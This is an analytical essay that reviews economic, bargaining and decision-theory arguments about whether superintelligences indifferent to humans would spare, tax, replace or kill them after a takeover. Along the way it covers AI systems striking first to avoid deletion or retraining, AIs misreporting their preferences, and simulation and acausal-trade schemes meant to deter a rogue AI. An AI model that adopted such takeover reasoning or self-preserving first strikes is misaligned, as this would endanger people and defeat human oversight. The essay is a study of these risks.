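In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) examines how self-interest might restrain a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. Thompson imagines one that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, humans can do nothing or punish it, for instance with fines or by cutting off its electricity. It would rather steal unpunished than buy, but would rather buy than be punished. Humans will punish it only if ignoring the theft would hurt them more than punishing it would. In that case, the superintelligence expects the punishment and buys the zinc.

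That case describes a world before any takeover. Thompson then takes away humanity's defences one at a time, starting with the power to punish. Suppose several superintelligences share Earth, none of which humans can punish, but people can move their work from one that robs them to a rival that takes less. The local superintelligence can steal everything and receive S this year, but after that it will get only a small income s, because people will have left. Or it can skim a moderate amount T every year, which leaves people just enough to make them stay. It prefers to skim if

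$$\delta\,(S-s)\ \ge\ S-T ,$$

where δ, its discount factor, is the value it puts on a unit received next year compared with a unit now. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, δ has to be at least two thirds. A superintelligence that discounted the future at up to 50 per cent a year would therefore still restrain itself, and that is very impatient by human standards.

Thompson mentions benevolence as one reason a rival might take less. A caring superintelligence with its own territory would be a refuge, and the possibility of people moving there could restrain its neighbours without any payment. But a superintelligence that would lose income when people left could close its borders. Moving would also do little good if factories in both territories were heating the planet.

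Thompson next considers a sole superintelligence. People have nowhere else to go, but they will produce less if it keeps taking everything from them. The same inequality applies, with T now standing for a tax. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, who may take only part of what their subjects make because they want more later. A patient superintelligence might commit itself to a fixed tax to give people a reason to produce more. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because a digital mind has no natural lifespan.

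He applies the same reasoning to slavery. An owner who wanted to maximize output would feed its slaves, educate them and treat their illnesses, as long as this made them produce more. People in that world would be alive but have no say in how they lived. The owner would also have no reason to look after anyone too old or ill to work.

In his bleakest case, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many others have shaky claims to the same zinc. It would gain nothing by holding back, but humans could decide to produce only what they need to live on, and to produce more only if it paid in advance. (Thompson bases this on a study of bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.) The superintelligence pays if

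$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{I}{E} ,$$

where E is what the trade is worth to it, I is what it gets by ignoring humans, and β is its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. If the trade is worth 80 and ignoring people is worth 60, it pays when β is at least 0.75. Otherwise it leaves them alone, and they live in poverty. Here the superintelligence can only trade, steal or ignore people. If it could also force them to work, refusing to produce would give them much less protection.

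Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: humans can't punish the superintelligence, they can't leave, and it is short-sighted.

### When machines can make the zinc

In Thompson's model, a patient superintelligence would be making a mistake if it stole everything, because nobody would replace the people who used to produce zinc and the superintelligence's income would fall. In a footnote, Thompson argues from comparative advantage that a superintelligence would have better uses for its processing power, such as interstellar engineering, than mundane work. But it could build simple machines that only mined zinc instead of doing the mining itself.

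Let R be the yearly income from machines that use the land and energy people used before. R then takes the place of s, and the superintelligence taxes people instead of replacing them only if

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{S-T}{S-R} .$$

With the earlier numbers, the discount factor has to be at least 0.67 if the machines earn 10 a year, and at least 0.86 if they earn 30. If they earn 40, the same as the tax, the factor would have to be 1, which means not discounting the future at all. If they earn more, no amount of patience protects people.

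Building the machines would also take resources, and a large investment that pays off slowly appeals most to a patient investor. Suppose the machines take 1,000 units to build and then earn 50 a year, while taxing people earns 40. A superintelligence that discounts the future at less than about 1.1 per cent a year would replace everyone. One that discounts it at more than 50 per cent would steal everything immediately. At rates in between, it would tax people and let them live, so people would be safest under a moderately impatient superintelligence.

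People wouldn't be safe for long, though. If the machines took only 100 units to build, the superintelligence would replace people at any discount rate below 25 per cent, and industrial expansion would keep making machines easier to build. It could also use people's taxes to build their replacements. Thompson's three failures are enough to produce the worst outcome in his model but aren't necessary for it, because a patient superintelligence could kill everyone simply because it had a better use for the resources they live on.

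Thompson also briefly considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect of its work. He suggests that people might bribe it to do less harm, and that the greater the harm, the stronger their reason to find a way to pay. That is true, but having a stronger reason doesn't give people the means to do so.

### Peace through contracts

Humans would be in a better position to bargain before a takeover, while AI systems still need human-owned computers and human courts still function. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could use this period. They consider AI systems at about human level that are powerful enough to be dangerous and have goals that conflict with ours. Under present law, a company would own such a system and could delete or retrain it at will. The system would therefore have a reason to strike first,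 and humans, knowing this, would have a reason to strike before it did.

Their numbers for this standoff are as follows.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

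Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably solve the problem, because it would make them better off only at humans' expense. The AIs would choose obedience over rebellion only if they received more than 1,000, and humans would uphold the arrangement only if they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met when a successful attack is worth 5,000, but not when it is worth 3,999, even though the dilemma is otherwise the same.

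Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which corporations already have. They don't expect humans and AI systems to sign a single peace contract, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side destroyed the other. They have in mind ordinary trades, such as computing power for a new vaccine. In their model, each trade gives both sides 3 units, so after 1,667 trades each side has more than 5,000, which is more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

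That calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally only mean that more deals were needed. But if each deal is worth a fraction d less than the one before, the whole series is worth at most 3/d. This limit exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 per cent. If d is any higher, no number of deals is enough. At one deal a day, that allows a discount rate of more than 20 per cent a year, so the condition isn't very demanding if trade is frequent. But if trade brought in little compared with what an attack could seize, peace would require an extremely low discount rate.

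Trade makes peace possible without making war irrational. An AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking too, since it gets 1,000 that way and nothing if it carries on trading. If V is the total value of future trade to it, and it thinks humans will keep the peace with probability q, it should keep the peace when

$$q>\frac{1000}{V-4000} .$$

If trade is worth 10,000, the AI needs to think there is more than a one in six chance that humans will keep the peace. If trade is worth only slightly more than 5,000, the AI has to be almost certain that they will.

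As evidence that trade prevents violence, Salib and Goldstein cite studies that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. None of these people could have replaced their trading partners with machines, so the evidence is most relevant to the years before AI systems can do without humans. Salib and Goldstein also quote a historian's account of a case in which creating wealth didn't protect the people who did it. The Portuguese Inquisition seized rich merchants' assets and used them to find more victims, even though this stifled the country's trade.

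Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the peace they describe depends on nobody knowing in advance when trade will end. If everyone knew the date on which humans would have nothing left to sell, an AI would gain by attacking just before it. Humans would then gain by attacking slightly earlier, and the AI, expecting this, would attack earlier still. If both sides became confident that human labour would soon be worthless, peace could collapse years before that happened.

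They hope trade will remain worthwhile long after machines are better than people at everything. Discussing the idea online, Salib imagined an AI that wants to find prime numbers and never has enough chips. Any chip it used in a maintenance robot couldn't be used to find primes, so it might rather pay people to look after its servers, perhaps with a vaccine that it can make easily. He accepted that this depends on which resource the AI is short of, and that people may be doomed if covering the whole Earth with solar panels is by far the easiest way to get more of it.

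Early in an industrial expansion, the scarce resources would probably include energy and the planet's capacity to shed heat safely, and humans need both. So the arrangement could plausibly last while AI systems were short of chips or skilled robots and humans could still fight back, but it would become fragile once the AIs could build their own workers. Salib and Goldstein propose it for AI systems that humans could still defeat, and it would be a mistake to rely on it with a single superintelligence.

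*Against Coercion* (2026) gives a reason AI systems might keep to a legal order even after they no longer need humans. It proposes giving each system ownership of the computers it needs and of its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. AI systems would benefit from these rights because they would need protection from each other as well as from us. That seems plausible when several superintelligences share Earth, but they could protect each other's property without protecting ours. Humans might still be safe if the weaker superintelligences feared that a law allowing the strong to rob humans would one day allow the strong to rob them too.

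### A price on human lives

An indifferent superintelligence could sell people's safety as well as their labour if it shared Earth with a caring superintelligence that would give up resources to keep them alive. In the example with 100 units of inputs, the indifferent superintelligence would keep a person if it received more than 9,880 units a year for doing so. The person's work would contribute only 120 units, so the caring superintelligence would have to give it almost the full value of the machines.

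The caring superintelligence could easily support humanity. The 200 galaxies it could offer in the earlier example come to about 2,500 stars for every person alive, far more than humans could earn in wages.

An indifferent superintelligence might keep people alive as an investment before it had found a buyer for their safety. Suppose it expected to sell that safety for 200 galaxies. It would keep people as uploads if it thought the chance of finding a buyer was more than one in 10,000. It would delay its expansion by a month so that people could reach shelters if it put the chance above about one in 650, and it would preserve the whole Earth if it put the chance above one in ten.

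These chances are so small because the offer is so generous. To avoid encouraging hostage-taking, the caring superintelligence might offer only 21 galaxies, one more than the seller would lose by preserving Earth. A seller that had to decide before knowing whether a buyer existed would then preserve Earth only if it were more than 95 per cent sure of finding one. A low offer therefore works if the caring superintelligence can make it at the time of the takeover. If the superintelligence might arrive later, it would do better with a reputation for generosity, though this would also invite extortion.

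The caring superintelligence would also have to tie its payment to the particular people alive at the takeover, and pay more if they were free and well. If it offered a fixed sum for the survival of the human species, the seller could keep a few thousand people and let the rest die. If it paid for each living human, the seller could breed more, perhaps in forms that needed less food.

None of this would help if the only superintelligence were indifferent to humans, because it would have no buyer on Earth, though it might keep some humans to trade with aliens later. It would also help less if no single superintelligence controlled people's safety. If 99 indifferent superintelligences were heating the planet together, none of them could provide a cool Earth to a buyer on its own. If one of them had a recognised claim to be paid for living humans, it would have a reason to object to the others'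 heat, so people might be safer if one of the superintelligences treated them as its property.

Human labour could be most useful in the first months after a takeover, when the caring superintelligence might own little and its promises might be hard to trust. Unless robots had already taken over most physical work, people would still be running many of the mines, farms and power stations that every superintelligence needed, so even the indifferent ones would have a reason to keep these workers alive until machines could replace them. By then, the caring superintelligence might be able to pay for their upkeep. But children, the old and the sick would need someone to pay for theirs from the start.

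## Adding up many small interests in human survival

Several superintelligences that shared Earth might decide its future together, by treaty or by merging into one successor. A joint decision could save humanity even if no single superintelligence would give up enough to do so alone. Suppose that twenty superintelligences hold equal shares of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies, and that sparing humanity would mean giving up 20 of them, a billionth of the total. Each superintelligence cares about humans just enough to give up 2 galaxies. None would give up 20 alone, but together they would give up as many as 40. If each gives up one, humans live and all twenty superintelligences are better off by their own values.

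Whether they would do this depends on how they combine their preferences, which economists call aggregation. The two main rules in the theory are to add up what an outcome is worth to each party, or to multiply what each party gains from reaching an agreement.

### Adding

Each party i gives an outcome x a utility Uᵢ(x), a number that is higher the more it likes the outcome. The group multiplies each utility by a weight wᵢ and picks the outcome with the largest total:

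$$W(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x).$$

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for this rule in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He proved that a group must decide this way if it meets two conditions. First, the group and all its members must judge a gamble by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Second, the group must prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as good for every member and better for someone.

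Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the proof with an example about fruit in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether they both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both gambles, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so neither prefers one gamble to the other. The group therefore must not prefer one either. If it counts two coconuts as zero, pleasing both people has to be worth as much as pleasing Ann alone plus pleasing Bob alone.

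So small interests in human survival add up. If a galaxy counts equally whoever owns it, sparing humans in the example gains 40 galaxies' worth of value and loses 20. Adding indifferent superintelligences to the group wouldn't change this, as long as the total loss stayed at 20 galaxies, because they would add nothing to either total.

Hostile interests also add up. Suppose a twenty-first superintelligence would give up three billionths of all resources, or 60 galaxies, to be rid of us. Sparing us is then worth 40 − 20 − 60 = −40 galaxies to the group, so it lets us die. Any hostility worth more than 20 galaxies would have been enough, because sparing us was worth only 40 − 20 = 20 galaxies without it.

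Humans aren't parties to the decision, so they count in this sum only through the superintelligences that care about them. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each of those superintelligences gets. The unanimity condition keeps every weight above zero, but a superintelligence with few factories might have to accept a very small one. In the example, humans would live if the hostile system had less than a third as much weight as each of the others.

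Giving every system the same weight would also encourage cheating. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on how an AI could act for all of humanity, points out that if the population can change, its members gain by creating, destroying or modifying one another to shift the total in their favour. A hostile superintelligence could increase its share of the weight by copying itself. Weights based on resources would be harder to manipulate, but they would favour whoever seized the most during the takeover.

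### Multiplying

The mathematician John Nash started from what the parties could expect without a deal. Let dᵢ be party i's utility if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that makes the product of everyone's gains as large as possible:

$$\bigl(U_1(x)-d_1\bigr)\times\bigl(U_2(x)-d_2\bigr)\times\dots\times\bigl(U_n(x)-d_n\bigr).$$

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derived this for two parties. He assumed that they wouldn't settle for an outcome if both could do better, that parties in identical positions gain equally, and that removing options they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice.

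In his example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. The ball is worth 2 points to Bill and 1 to Jack, so maximizing the equally weighted sum of their gains would leave it with Bill. But then Bill would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would fall to 56. Jack gains less from the swap, so an extra point for him raises the product more.

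The same thing happens with human survival. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a small change Δᵢ in party i's utility then counts as

$$\frac{\Delta_i}{U_i-d_i}.$$

Each party's interest in humans is divided by its gain from the whole agreement. A party that would do nearly as well without a deal gains little from one, so its wishes count heavily.

Suppose each of the twenty carers holds 800 million galaxies under a treaty, the hostile superintelligence holds 4 billion, and nobody can trade territory. If the talks failed, a war would leave each carer with 600 million and the hostile system with 3 billion. Each carer therefore gains 200 million galaxies from the treaty, and the hostile system gains 1 billion. Sparing humans is worth one galaxy to each carer after subtracting its own loss. As a share of each carer's gain, added across all twenty, that is 20/200 million, or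 10 parts in 100 million. The hostile system's objection is worth 60 galaxies, or 6 parts in 100 million of its gain, so humans live. If the hostile system could have kept 3.6 billion galaxies in a war, it would gain only 400 million from the treaty. Its objection would then count for 15 parts in 100 million, and humans would die, even though no system's feelings about them had changed.

Letting the parties pay each other makes things worse for humans here. Nash shows that if two bargainers can pay each other in something like money, whose value to each is proportional to the amount, they choose the option with the greatest total gain and split that gain equally. With galaxies as the money, human survival then depends on the same sum as before, and what would happen if talks failed affects only who pays whom. Even if the twenty carers could have protected Earth by force, they would accept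 payment to let us die. Our deaths would leave them only 20 galaxies worse off, after counting what they would save by not having to spare us, and the hostile system would pay up to 60.

Nash's first model assumes that neither party can affect the other's wellbeing without its consent. That doesn't hold for superintelligences on one planet, since any of them could overheat it. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations where threats matter. If a superintelligence aimed a weapon at Earth, those that care about humans would be left with less if talks failed, so they would have to accept worse terms even if it never fired.

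### Merging into one successor

A treaty needs constant enforcement, and AI systems might avoid that by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs with two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with each other's secrets. Companies that merge avoid some of this but have to keep their managers and staff acting in the owners' interests. Two AIs could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, then give it everything they own. They would need to check the new system only once, while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than verifying what an existing AI is running.

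Dai suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge in this way until only one was left. If the twenty carers in the example merged with equal weights, the sole resulting superintelligence would have a large enough interest in human survival to save us, even though each carer's interest was too small. No carer would have to keep paying anyone afterwards.

But rational systems might refuse to merge. Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai imagined one AI that wants at least 60 per cent of the universe to be paperclips and another that wants at least 60 per cent to be staples. A merged AI that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed and drop the other. The AI with the less likely goal would foresee this and refuse to merge.

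A coin toss could solve the problem. Participants in the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem considered two such AIs that each had a 30 per cent chance of winning a war. Both would rather toss a coin and build a successor that served only the winner than fight. One participant objected that the original AIs would have to do all the work of picking this outcome, and that the successor wouldn't embody their joint preferences.

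That objection matters a great deal for humans. If our twenty carers drew lots and the winner took all 20 billion galaxies, the winner would let everyone die, because sparing humans would mean losing 20 galaxies and it values their survival at only 2. The other nineteen carers' concern would not count. All twenty would prefer a lottery that required the winner to spare humans, because each would expect to lose one galaxy (a one in twenty chance of losing 20) and gain something it values at two. They would have to agree on that requirement before the draw, because afterwards the winner would have no reason to accept it.

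Differences in belief can also prevent a merger. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked alien safe. Its contents are worth 3 points to each AI, and trying a combination uses up 2 points. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 points from trying its own. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance. It would expect 1.35 points from trying either one, less than the 2 it would use up, so it would try neither. Similarly, if two caring superintelligences trusted different plans for keeping humans alive, a successor that averaged their beliefs could reject both plans.

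A merger would also remove a protection that humans might otherwise have. Hanson has argued that robots far more capable than people might leave us a comfortable retirement if they kept the peace with us through the same laws they used among themselves. Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves. Dai adds that an AI that lets humans shut it down may be unable to merge with one that doesn't. The AIs that humans control best could therefore be left out of a merger.

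All this assumes that a superintelligence has something like a utility function that it can write down and average with another. If its goals are spread through a neural network that even it can't fully interpret, a successor might easily lose a concern that makes up only a few billionths of the whole, and the builders might not notice.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

Every superintelligence that cared about human survival would benefit from it, including those that gave up nothing to secure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains why this can discourage contributions: if others are providing the benefit, I get it without contributing, and if they aren't, my contribution won't bring it about. Sometimes a few members of a group free ride on the rest, and sometimes nobody contributes and everyone goes without. Humans would be unharmed if only a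 few of the superintelligences that cared about them free rode, but they would die if none contributed.

In the example, if one carer refused to contribute, the other nineteen would need to give up only 1.05 galaxies each and would still gain. Even if nine refused, the other eleven would be willing to give up 1.8 each. If a tenth refused, the remaining ten would have to give up the full 2 galaxies each and would have no reason to contribute. Each carer would like to be one of the nine who refuse, but if more than nine refuse, humans die.

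A binding agreement stops members from leaving after they sign, but it can't make them sign. The twenty could each promise to contribute only if all the others did. Then anyone who refused would keep one galaxy but lose human survival, which it values at two. But a carer might refuse anyway, expecting the other nineteen to go ahead without it because they would still want to. The promise removes the temptation to refuse only if the nineteen couldn't change their minds, and in that case a single miscalculation would kill all humans.

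Carers could also misreport how much they care. If the group divides the loss according to how much each member cares, a carer gains by pretending to be indifferent. If the group adds up its members' reports and those who care more don't bear more of the loss, carers and hostile systems both gain by exaggerating. Superintelligences that could read each other's minds would avoid both problems, unless one had edited its own mind first.

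The temptation is weaker when humans need the superintelligences to hold back. Any one of them could overheat the planet, so a carer couldn't keep expanding and rely on the others to protect us. It would need to be confident that the others would hold back too. Suppose restraint loses each carer one galaxy and is worth two to it if everyone joins in. A carer should then hold back only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that all nineteen others will. If they decide independently, each of them has to be more than 96 per cent likely to hold back. A binding agreement works well here, because each carer wants to sign if the rest do.

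Forethought's work on moral public goods, meaning things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, suggests that how much each agent cares might matter less if agents coordinate well. If enough of them care even a little, they could all shift their spending towards the shared goal. In the example, a carer acting alone would have to give up 20 galaxies, but in the group it gives up only one because 19 others each do the same. With a hundred carers instead of ten, each would need to care only a tenth as much.

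### When there is plenty for everyone

Superintelligences with different goals might not need to bargain hard if there were enough resources for everyone. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes this argument in his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, but about human institutions that expect AI to expand resources enormously. He assumes that utility grows with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same utility.

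Suppose two parties start with half of everything each. If resources grow by 50 per cent and one party takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had, but if resources grow a thousandfold, the same split leaves it 200 times richer. With thousandfold growth, the first party also gains little by taking more than half. An equal split multiplies its resources by 1,000 and taking 90 per cent multiplies them by 1,800, which is only 9 per cent better on a logarithmic scale. If a failed grab would leave it where it started, it should try only when its chance of success is above 92 per cent. With growth of 50 per cent, a chance of 41 per cent would be enough.

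For superintelligences, the expansion could be vastly larger. All the starlight in the affectable universe provides about 3 × 10³³ times the power of human industry. One of twenty equal systems with logarithmic utility would gain about 77 points of utility from its fair share and only 3 more from taking everything. It could give up a billionth of that share for humans and lose almost no utility.

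Some values don't level off like this. A superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible values the last galaxy as much as the first. With a thousandfold expansion, it would try to take 90 per cent if its chance of success were above 56 per cent, and further growth would not raise that threshold. The article version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges in a note that the logarithm isn't quite right even for people. Most would be far keener to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million, although the formula treats these as equal. That helps Drexler's case with people, but it isn't evidence that AI systems would have the same preferences.

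Still, a system with limitless wants and a carer with modest ones can get along, because the carer needs only one planet. How well humans do depends on the rule the two systems use to compromise. Suppose they merge, with weights that make the carer's concern for humans count as much as the other system having one more galaxy. Sparing humans would lose 20 galaxies, so humans die. Nash's bargaining rule instead compares each loss with what that system gains from the deal. The 20 galaxies are about a billionth of the insatiable system's gain. If human survival is a millionth of the carer's gain, it counts a thousand times as much, and humans live. The carer also wouldn't trade human survival for more galaxies, because it already has all the galaxies it wants.

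Abundant resources don't help when the parties want opposite things for the same planet. Humans either survive or they don't, so extra galaxies can't give both sides what they want. A hostile superintelligence that already had nearly everything else it wanted would be very hard to compensate for letting humans live. Drexler's article recognises a similar problem with people who value having power over others.

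### One carer among a hundred

Suppose only one of a hundred equal superintelligences cares about humans, and the rest are indifferent. It would give up 100 galaxies, half a millionth of what it owns, to save us. The table compares this with the earlier groups, assuming that all the superintelligences report their preferences honestly and keep their word.

| How they decide | Twenty slight carers | Twenty slight carers and one hostile system | One carer and 99 indifferent systems |
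|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, with equal weights | Humans live | Humans die | Humans live |
| Nash's rule, with payments | Humans live | Humans die | Humans live |
| Nash's rule, without payments | Humans live | Depends on how each would do if talks failed | Humans live, unless the carer gains over five times as much from the deal as each of the others |
| Majority vote | Humans live | Humans live | Humans die |
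| The winner of a lottery decides alone | Humans die | Humans die | Humans have a 1 in 100 chance |

Voting among superintelligences protects humans from a hostile minority, but it ignores how strongly a lone superintelligence cares about them. Adding up the strength of each one's preferences takes that into account, but it also lets a hostile minority prevail if its preferences are strong enough. A caring superintelligence would therefore want different rules depending on what the others wanted, and so would its opponents. They could then fight over which rule to use.

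A superintelligence that is alone in caring about humans gives up a lot even when they survive. Under Nash's rule with payments, all hundred parties have to agree and they split the gain equally, so the lone carer gives up about 99 of the 100 galaxies it was willing to give up. If it had been willing to give up only 19, humans would die under every rule in the table, because no other party would make up the difference.

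Even a superintelligence that cares more about humans could accept a good enough offer to let us die. If one of the other systems turned out to be hostile and would give more than 80 galaxies to be rid of us, the one that cares would do better by its own values to accept. It would refuse if it were unwilling to let people be killed in exchange for anything. The others might then go ahead without its consent, and humans would live only if it could stop them.

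## Protection from superintelligences elsewhere

If every superintelligence on Earth were indifferent to humans, no bargain between them would save us, because none would ask for our survival. But aliens might have built a caring superintelligence somewhere else, or humans might have built one in a branch of history where alignment succeeded, meaning that their AI wanted what they intended it to want. It couldn't stop the factories on Earth, but it would own resources that an indifferent superintelligence here might want.

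### Selling humans to aliens

The simplest way for a distant caring superintelligence to pay is to meet the one from Earth and trade with it:

1. An indifferent superintelligence takes over Earth and expects its probes to run into aliens eventually.
2. Some aliens, or the superintelligences they built, would give up resources to bring back a lost species.
3. The indifferent superintelligence therefore keeps humans, or records of them, as something to sell.
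4. The aliens buy them and give them somewhere to live.

This argument doesn't rely on unusual decision theory. The superintelligence only has to expect that aliens would buy humans, much as a demolition firm saves old fireplaces because it expects to sell them. But it could sell brain scans instead of living people, and by Greenblatt's figures, scanning everyone would delay its expansion by only about two days. Unless the aliens would pay much more for people who had never died, it would have no reason to wait while its machines built shelters.

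It would also need to be extremely patient. If the nearest expanding aliens are 100 million light years away, the two civilisations would take about 50 million years to meet, even if both expanded at nearly the speed of light. A superintelligence with a discount rate of 0.001 per cent a year would barely mind a month's delay, but over 50 million years it would multiply the value of what the aliens gave in return by about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, leaving almost nothing. To keep at least half that value, the discount rate would have to be below about one part in 70 million a year.

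Soares thinks that a sale of copies of human minds to aliens is more likely than any of the stranger rescues below, but he isn't comforted by it. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a September 2024 essay by David Matolcsi, he wrote that many entities might bid for the copies and that few of them would be our friends. He mainly advises people to expect oblivion after a takeover.

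### Trading without meeting

A caring superintelligence that can never contact Earth might still pay for us through acausal trade. The usual example relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which tiny chance events keep splitting history into branches. All the branches are real, but some carry more weight than others, much as some outcomes are more probable than others. The trade would work like this:

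1. In some branches, humans succeed at alignment and end up with galaxies to spare. In others, an indifferent superintelligence takes over and wants, say, paperclips.
2. The successful humans care about people in the failed branches. With their own superintelligence's help, they work out which indifferent superintelligences would spare humans in return for payment.
3. They make paperclips in their own branch on behalf of those superintelligences and none for the others.
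4. The indifferent superintelligence predicts all this and spares humans, because that leads to more paperclips across all the branches.

The last step needs a particular way of making decisions, which a puzzle called Newcomb's problem illustrates. You can take a closed box, or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what your choice causes, you should take both boxes because the money is already in place. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, you should leave the $1,000 because the predictor based its decision on how you decide. On average, people who leave it do better if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

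Sparing humans can't cause anything to happen in another branch, so a superintelligence that followed causal decision theory would refuse the trade. One that followed functional decision theory would accept if

$$(2q-1)\,r\,a>c .$$

Here c is the fraction of its resources that a superintelligence loses by sparing humans, and a is the fraction of their own resources that the successful branches offer it in return. The weight of the successful branches relative to the failed ones is r, and q is the chance that those making the offer predict the superintelligence's behaviour correctly. If successes and failures weigh the same and the predictions are perfect, any offer larger than the loss is enough. If the predictions were right only 51 per cent of the time, the offer would have to be 50 times as large.

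Decision theorists don't agree that functional decision theory is correct. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique by a decision theorist, describes the standard view that being irrational can sometimes leave you better off. A man who would refuse to pay a blackmailer, even at great harm to himself, gives nobody a reason to blackmail him. On the standard view, that doesn't make it rational to refuse if someone blackmails him anyway. Acausal trade depends on rejecting this view, and nobody knows whether a future superintelligence would reject it.

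Another problem, raised by one of Matolcsi's readers, is that an AI would have to make its largest sacrifice during and just after the takeover, when it might still be bad at predicting distant civilisations. If its early choices didn't depend on what those civilisations would do, the civilisations would have no reason to reward those choices.

### Making an AI doubt that its world is real

Simulations might influence an AI that was too young or too conventional for acausal trade. Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list in 2007 that humans could deter a rogue AI by making it unsure whether its observations were real. In his example, the AI is about to turn Earth into hardware to calculate a number to 400 decimal places. The blog post *Things that could go wrong* (December 2007) called such a plan only a possible last line of defence, because so much could go wrong with it.

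The same blog discussed an earlier puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga. Dr. Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded, somewhat uneasily, that Dr. Evil should surrender because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it anthropic capture. The EA Forum defines this as a way of controlling an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave as its simulators would want.

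One critic of Nelson's plan argued that a rogue AI could make itself unable to understand such threats before it looked at the outside world. Anyone who simulated it would then see that threatening it was pointless. Matolcsi's version avoids this by offering a reward:

1. Humans who have succeeded at alignment and settled much of the universe spend a little of what they own on simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations have to fool only an AI that is just clever enough to take over. If computers can't manage that, the humans can use real planets under fake stars.
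2. An AI takes over in one of the simulations. To pass the test, it must prevent rival AIs, leave humans unharmed, and rewrite itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out where it is.
3. If it passes, the humans outside give it ten real planets. If it fails, the most it can expect is a server to run on.
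4. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell which situation it is in, so it does what would earn the reward. By the time it becomes confident that its world is real, it has already bound itself to leave humans alone.

Suppose the AI wants as many planets as possible and assigns probability s to being in one of these simulations. Sparing humans gains it ten planets if it is in one and loses it one planet if it isn't, so it should spare them when 10s is greater than 1 − s, which means when s is above one in eleven. Matolcsi would deduct planets for people killed in the takeover and give only two planets if the AI kept everyone as uploads. He would add ten if the AI improved Earth in ways he approved of and its inhabitants didn't really mind.

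Ten planets wouldn't compensate an AI that minded delaying its expansion, since a one-year delay would lose it three galaxies. Matolcsi admits this and thinks humanity could easily offer one ten-millionth of its future resources. If everyone now alive got an equal share of those resources, 800 people could provide that amount by giving up their entire shares. An offer this small can be enough because the humans want one particular planet, while the AI is just as happy with planets elsewhere.

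Matolcsi says his plan could work even on an AI that doesn't reason acausally. An AI that follows causal decision theory ignores what other branches might do in return, but it cares whether it is in a simulation, because sparing humans there would cause it to receive planets. This argument avoids the dispute about functional decision theory, but it requires the AI to reason about its own location the way Elga recommends for Dr. Evil.

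Soares replied that the number of simulations makes no difference. Suppose there are N simulated takeovers for every real one, and the simulators divide B planets equally among the AIs that pass. The AI is then N times as likely to be in a simulation as in reality, but its reward there is only B/N planets. Its expected gain is proportional to

$$N\times\frac{B}{N}=B ,$$

so N cancels out. Matolcsi agrees that this is true of an AI that strictly maximises the expected number of planets. He would run many simulations anyway, in case the AI is more like a person, who might think "I'm probably in a simulation" and act on that.

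An AI that reasoned like this might be easy to exploit. Several readers pointed out that anyone with enough computers could make it similar offers, so it might give away everything it had. Another reader noted that the AI, after winning, could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self that killing humans was safe. Matolcsi thinks the AI would struggle to outbid humans, because some humans would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally wouldn't.

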